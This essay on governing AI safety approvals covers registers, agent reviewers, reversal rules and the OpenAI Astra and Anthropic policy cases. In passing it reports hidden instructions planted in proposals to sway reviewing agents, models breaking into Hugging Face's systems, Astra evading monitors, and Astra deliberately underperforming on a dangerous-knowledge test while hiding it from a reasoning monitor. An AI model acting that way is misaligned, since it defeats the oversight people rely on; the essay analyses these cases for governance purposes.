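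TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points for disagreeing. It also tests judgment about research proposals rather than safeguards, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. The result therefore doesn't prove that a model would make bad decisions about filters. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did little better than guessing on TASTE despite being among the leaders on general tests of agents' abilities, so we can't assume that a model that writes excellent code also has good judgment about safety.

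The experts also agreed less often than the 77% figure implies. When researchers scored proposals alone, their estimated agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% after they talked and Baig and colleagues set aside the less confident judgments, and to 77% when close calls were also dropped. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. The head of safeguards, who reviews SD-014 alone, is in the same position as the researchers who agreed 53% of the time.

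#### Blind spots, manipulation and accountability

Monperrus accepts that copies of one model may share blind spots about security flaws, and suggests using specialised reviewers or several agents built on different models, all of which must agree. Different models should help, though they may have learned from much of the same text. Software developers have begun to work this way. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes setting Claude and GPT to find flaws in each other's work. Willison also quotes a caution from Anthropic's post that this kind of review can be "myopic". The company's engineers had to steer Claude away from over-engineering the system in response to hypothetical concerns. Reviewers that always find something are also tiring, and a head of safeguards who gets thirty objections to each design may stop reading them.

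An author can also try to manipulate a reviewing agent by hiding an instruction in the proposal, such as one to ignore a weakness, and Monperrus concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this. People can be persuaded too, but they don't usually obey an instruction just because it appears in the text they are reviewing. The risk is greater in a register where agents write the proposals, since an agent may be especially good at writing text that sways a reviewer built on the same model.

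A human approver is also easier to hold accountable. A company can question the head of safeguards about a bad decision, discipline her or take away her authority. It can retrain or replace a model, but the model has no job or reputation to lose, and the company would still need a person to answer for relying on it. Monperrus acknowledges that automated approval leaves this accountability gap. Open-source projects' policies generally permit help from AI but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026).

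Accountability alone doesn't improve anyone's judgment. If the head signs thirty records a day without reading them, the company has someone to blame, but its designs are no safer. Blaming her would also be unfair, because nobody could properly check thirty designs in a day. Her accountability is useful if it gives her a reason to look closely and the company gives her the time. On present evidence, she should consider an agent's review, but her decision shouldn't depend on whether the agent found anything.

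### Writing down a view before reading the recommendation

One remedy is to require approvers to write down the evidence for their decisions. The chevp-ai-framework project already asks for this, but a statement written after reading an agent's draft can easily become a paraphrase of it. In TASTE, researchers recorded their own scores before hearing anyone else's, which suggests that approvers should write their statements before reading the draft.

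For SD-014, the head could first see only the question of whether to loosen the filter. She would write down how many harmful requests in a hundred she would accept the filter missing, and which tests she wanted to see. If her list included "the main languages our users write in", she would notice that the tests were English-only as soon as she opened the record, even if no agent had commented on it. The exercise might take ten minutes, and is meant to reduce automation bias by giving her a view of her own to compare with the agent's.

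A second person could do the same separately, and the two could then discuss any differences, which would catch some misreadings. But the procedure comes from a study of research proposals, and Baig and colleagues measured whether it brought people into agreement, not whether they were right. Two people can persuade each other of a wrong answer, so a company that tries this should keep the original answers to see later whose was closer to correct.

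### Testing the design against something outside the document

A simple test can catch a flaw that careful reading misses. The flaw in Snowflake's script was hard to see, but an apostrophe in an issue's title was enough to end the quoted text and make the rest of the title part of the command. Even an ordinary title such as "Can't connect" would probably have made the script misbehave. A reviewer who opened a trial issue with such a title might have found the problem in a minute without understanding the code.

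The test requests have to come from outside the proposal. The second agent reran the drafting agent's 100 requests, so its matching result showed only that the drafting agent had counted correctly. New requests could come from real users' attempts or a fluent speaker's translations. If the filter stopped 94 of the original requests but only 70 of the new ones, the head would learn more from that difference than from comments on the text.

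An agent can run the tests for her, provided someone outside the drafting team chooses the material and she sees the failures as well as the score. If she read the six requests that got through, she would know whether they were vague questions about germs or working instructions for a weapon.

### A named lead for the safety of the whole system

More reviewers won't help if each looks at only one part. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this in teams of agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and their business goal was to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

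The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient on average, while a budget of $1,000 would pay for treating only 14 people. The agents therefore had to weigh missed cases against money, which is the same kind of choice as the cut-off in SD-014.

The researchers gave the task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less with two other models. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did.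 Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. When they adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference between the single agent and the team shrank by 84%.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably make the team's program as safe as the single agent's. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review each other, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The reviewers ran on the same model as the single agent, so the model was evidently capable of detecting the problem. A shared blind spot therefore can't be the whole explanation.

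The most reliable fix was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. Naming a lead without writing the specification worked with three of the five models and unevenly with the others, while the specification alone helped only modestly. Combining the two also worked best when agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap. The lead was always an AI agent and all the models were Anthropic's, so the experiments don't show how well a human lead would do.

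Human organisations have the same weakness, and SD-014 is an example. The head accepted a looser filter because another system checks conversations afterwards. Suppose the team that runs the other system then relaxes its own settings because the filter stops most harmful requests first. Each team would have made a reasonable decision about its own part, but nobody would have decided how many harmful requests may get past both. A named lead for misuse safeguards as a whole would have to decide that before either team changed anything.

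In the experiments, the lead could rewrite anyone's work. That authority needs adjusting for a safety register, because a lead who rewrote SD-014 would become one of its authors, and separation of duties would then prevent that person from accepting it. It would be simpler to let the lead hold any record at "proposed" until the team had dealt with a concern, and let the team do the rewriting.

### Saving people's time for the decisions that need it

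All of these measures take time, so a company can't apply them to everything. Huang and Zhou describe sorting an agent's requests with fixed rules that block the most dangerous actions, allow the harmless ones, and send the rest to a person. The rules are based on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. This should reduce approval fatigue. The Claude Code team's classifier does something similar.

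But the sorting rules then determine what no person will ever see. In SD-014, a rule based only on whether the setting can be reversed would let the change through, because the company can move the filter's cut-off from 0.70 back to 0.60 in seconds. The company couldn't take back the instructions that someone had received in the meantime, so the rule has to consider whether the harm can be reversed.

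The rules that decide which designs can skip human review are therefore a safety design too, and probably the one that most deserves the head's time. An agent can propose them and test them against past cases, but a person should decide whether to accept them.

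## When does an acceptance lapse, and who may reopen or reverse it?

An acceptance that was right when it was made can be wrong three months later. The head of safeguards accepted SD-014, which loosened a misuse filter, partly because a separate system checks conversations afterwards. If another team switches that system off in May, that reason no longer holds, but the register still shows "accepted" and the looser filter stays in place.

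Under CleverAgents' rules, an accepted record loses that status only when a newer record supersedes it. That works for a choice of database, but it is too slow when someone needs to undo a change to a safeguard tonight and won't know until next week what should replace it.

### Five changes that can follow acceptance

A safety register needs rules for superseding a decision and for four other changes. *Suspension* pauses a decision while someone investigates a problem. *Expiry* ends it on a date fixed in advance. *Reversal* withdraws it because it was wrong or its reasons no longer hold. An *emergency exception* lets someone depart from the decision first and seek approval afterwards. The assignments below of who may make each change are a proposal based on separation of duties, not a published standard.

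| Change | Who should be able to make it | What the record must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Superseding | Anyone with authority to accept the new decision | Links in both directions, and the reason for the change |
| Suspension | Any member of the safety staff, and perhaps an automated check | The trigger, the time, and the setting that applies meanwhile |
| Expiry | Nobody, since the date takes effect by itself; an extension needs a new acceptance | The date and every renewal |
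| Reversal | The person who accepted the decision, or someone with authority over them | The original acceptance, what was wrong, and what happened while it was in force |
| Emergency exception | One authorised person acts, and a different one approves or refuses afterwards | Why it couldn't wait, both times, and a deadline for the approval |

These assignments are appropriate only if ending the acceptance makes things safer. Suspending SD-014 moves the cut-off from 0.70 back to the stricter 0.60, so a tester on night duty should be able to do it alone. But suspending a record that had tightened a filter would loosen it, so that should require a full acceptance. To prevent suspensions from loosening filters, a register can store a fallback setting with each record and require the fallback to be at least as strict as the setting it replaces.

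After a reversal, someone must also review what happened while the acceptance was in force. If the head withdraws SD-014 in June because the filter missed most harmful requests in Arabic, her team must recheck three months of conversations. The team needs the old entry to know which three months, so a reversal should never delete it.

Emergency exceptions tend to stay in force after the emergency ends. At Bashi AI, four emergency merges never received the approval they were supposed to get afterward. If nobody approves an exception by its deadline, the system should return to the stricter setting. A late approval should be recorded with the date it was given, so readers can tell how long the exception ran without approval.

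Version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, in force until February 2026, covered a related case, in which Anthropic found that a model needed stronger safeguards than it could put in place at once. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and had to share the plan with the Board and the Trust. If no interim measure was good enough, the company would withdraw the model and could restore it once it met the full standard. The policy therefore set the condition for restoring a model before anyone was under pressure to relax it.

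### Conditions and expiry dates

An acceptance is easier to end if its record states what would end it. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI documents why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may fail. For models under the EU AI Act, the company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for acceptance. The framework's examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that raise the risk, and a serious incident.

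OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exemption is the weakest, since release dates slip and people may keep using the old model.

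All of this requires OpenAI to reconsider a document. The framework doesn't specify who decides that a condition has failed, or whether the model stays in use while the company reassesses it.

For SD-014, the head could have written that her acceptance holds only while the later check covers every conversation, the filter blocks at least 90% of harmful test requests, and the model behind it is no better at biology than the one her team tested. Each condition also needs an owner. If the team that runs the later check has never heard of SD-014, it won't know to warn her before switching the check off.

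Some reasons for accepting a design stop holding without any event that would prompt a review, as when attackers slowly get better at rewording their requests. An expiry date covers those cases. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy in effect set one by requiring the company to re-approve its main set of safeguards at least once a year. The head's acceptance of SD-014 could also expire on 12 June, when her waiver for the English-only tests runs out, unless someone has closed the gap by then.

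Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead requires review after the fact. When a Risk Report discusses past internal deployments that earlier reports didn't cover, it must explain how the company made those deployment decisions and assess them against what it has learned since. It must also cover noteworthy departures from the previous report's safeguards, even temporary ones.

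This is a useful discipline, and few registers have anything like it. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments between reports and is also one of the two people who approve the report evaluating those deployments. The policy doesn't require anyone to reverse a decision that no longer appears reasonable, even though the model may by then have been in use inside the company for months.

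### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's finding on the hacking ability of its Astra model went through several of these changes in four weeks. The background was a security incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing those models with weakened refusals of cyberattack requests. It promised to take its review of the incident to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

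On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, the one above High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given a general goal. OpenAI paused any Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

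The post attributes the conclusion to "us". It doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group, which is supposed to judge such questions, and it gives no test scores. The date is slightly uncertain, because the post dates the conclusion to the previous night and OpenAI later dated it to 7 August.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold. After the Hugging Face incident, staff had also gone through paused research work item by item to decide what could safely resume, but the post doesn't list those decisions or identify who made them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the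 framework that defines "Critical".

OpenAI still wrote that Astra "may" meet the threshold, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined that it did. A register with only "Critical" and "not Critical" would encourage the same overstatement, so it needs a third entry, such as "treat as Critical until tests are complete".

The reason for the pause is also unclear. Fortune connects it with the framework's commitment to stop at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's later account, the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems. Both may be true, but a record should state the cause of a suspension plainly, because the cause determines what has to be fixed before anyone lifts it.

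On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. It made this public four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say who had checked that the run met them.

**On 1 September**, that same post confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tried it on 20 recent flaws, where it far outperformed its predecessor. In trials under expert supervision, it broke into a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system. The post, which again names nobody, also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so the public had no chance to question the finding of danger before the safeguards were accepted.

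OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the first of these documents to identify who accepted anything. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The card doesn't give a name or date for that decision, or disclose whether the group attached conditions. OpenAI keeps the full Safeguards Report internal, partly because it could help attackers.

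The card reports that Irregular, an outside security lab, saw Astra find serious new flaws but make no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating was therefore a judgment, and OpenAI chose the more cautious label. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to.

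OpenAI has kept a dated change log for the card. On 9 September it added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The log is good practice, but it doesn't show whether leadership had considered that limitation on 3 September or reviewed its decision on 9 September.

### Changing the rules behind an acceptance

A company can also change what its acceptances mean by rewriting its rules, as Anthropic did on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Under the policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust. These two officers also accept risk assessments, so they propose the rules for their own acceptances. The Trust can advise against a change but cannot block it.

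The policy requires Anthropic to record changes between versions in a changelog. The October 2024 entry has eleven headed paragraphs on what changed. The February 2026 entry, which covers a much bigger change, is two sentences long and refers readers to a blog post. Anthropic's policy page has marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates but not for this one. A list of the old commitments and what became of each would be readable, even if a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might not be.

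In the largest change, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The company's blog post never uses the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called this the biggest change in his own post, as GovAI notes, but someone who relied on the official log could have missed it.

Anthropic gave three reasons besides its argument about competitors:

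- Capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but didn't establish that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft by states "currently not possible".

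Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought that would betray the policy's purpose.

In GovAI's analysis, Williams and Freund object that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a believable warning because it would have been costly, and Anthropic won't cause the same alarm by reporting high risk and going ahead anyway. Other companies might treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own rules. Some critics complained that Anthropic had let people think the old promise was binding, when a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them.

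Williams and Freund came to view the update more favourably. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't follow, and they note that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguard. That seems right about the decision, but it doesn't excuse the problems with the log. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to.

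Anthropic activated its main set of safeguards in May 2025, so the first yearly re-approval would have been due by about May 2026. The current policy no longer requires yearly re-approval, and neither the changelog nor the blog post mentions the removal. Little may have been lost, because every few months the same two officers now approve a Risk Report that covers those safeguards. But a reader has to compare two long documents to discover the change. When a company changes its rules, it should list the acceptances that relied on the old ones and state whether each still stands.

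OpenAI's rule for its Frontier Governance Framework is better than Anthropic's on content but worse on timing. OpenAI must publish the changes and the reasons for any material update, but it has 30 days afterwards to do so. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

### Should an automated check be able to suspend an acceptance?

One possible rule would let an automated check suspend an acceptance but allow only a person to restore it. Neither company's published policy contains this rule for safety decisions, so the case for it is an inference from how OpenAI halts agents that are running.

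When OpenAI's internal monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For Astra's customers, the software can pause a task automatically. In both cases doubt leads to a pause, which is the right default when continuing could do lasting harm. A check on SD-014 could work the same way, returning the filter to 0.60 without waiting for a person to act.

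The obvious drawback is false alarms. Suppose the check sends the filter 100 new harmful requests every night and suspends SD-014 if the filter blocks fewer than 90. If the filter still blocks 94% on average, chance alone will trigger a suspension on almost 4% of nights, or about once a month. If its true rate has fallen to 85%, the check will suspend SD-014 on about nine nights in ten. The company can reduce the problem by testing more. With 1,000 requests a night and the same 90% threshold, false alarms due to chance almost disappear.

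A false alarm on SD-014 would do little harm, since the filter would just refuse a few more biology students until morning. Stopping a large training run is far more expensive and disruptive, so people will push harder to lift the stop. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its new security work, and it expects Astra's monitors to interrupt some legitimate tasks.

That pressure is the rule's main weakness, because requiring a person to restore an acceptance doesn't ensure a careful decision. In some OpenAI products, a user whose task the monitor paused can read an explanation and choose to resume. That is reasonable for everyday work, but the user wants the task finished. The deputy who commissioned SD-014 would have a similar interest if he could lift its suspension.

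Restoring an acceptance should therefore meet the same conditions as making one. Whoever restores it should record what caused the alarm and what has changed since. As soon as the check has suspended the record, it can run a larger sample so that the head has better evidence by the time she arrives. There should be a deadline for stopping but none for restoring. If the same alarm goes off three times in a month, someone more senior should decide whether the filter or the check is at fault, so that the head doesn't start restoring the acceptance out of habit.

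A check that raises no alarm is weaker evidence than one that does. OpenAI warns that its monitor for customers can miss misbehaviour or step in too late. When researchers told Astra to do worse on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. If SD-014 depends on the model being no better at biology than the one the team tested, an automated test might keep reporting no change after the model has improved. The record would therefore still need its expiry date in June, even if the test had never reported a change.
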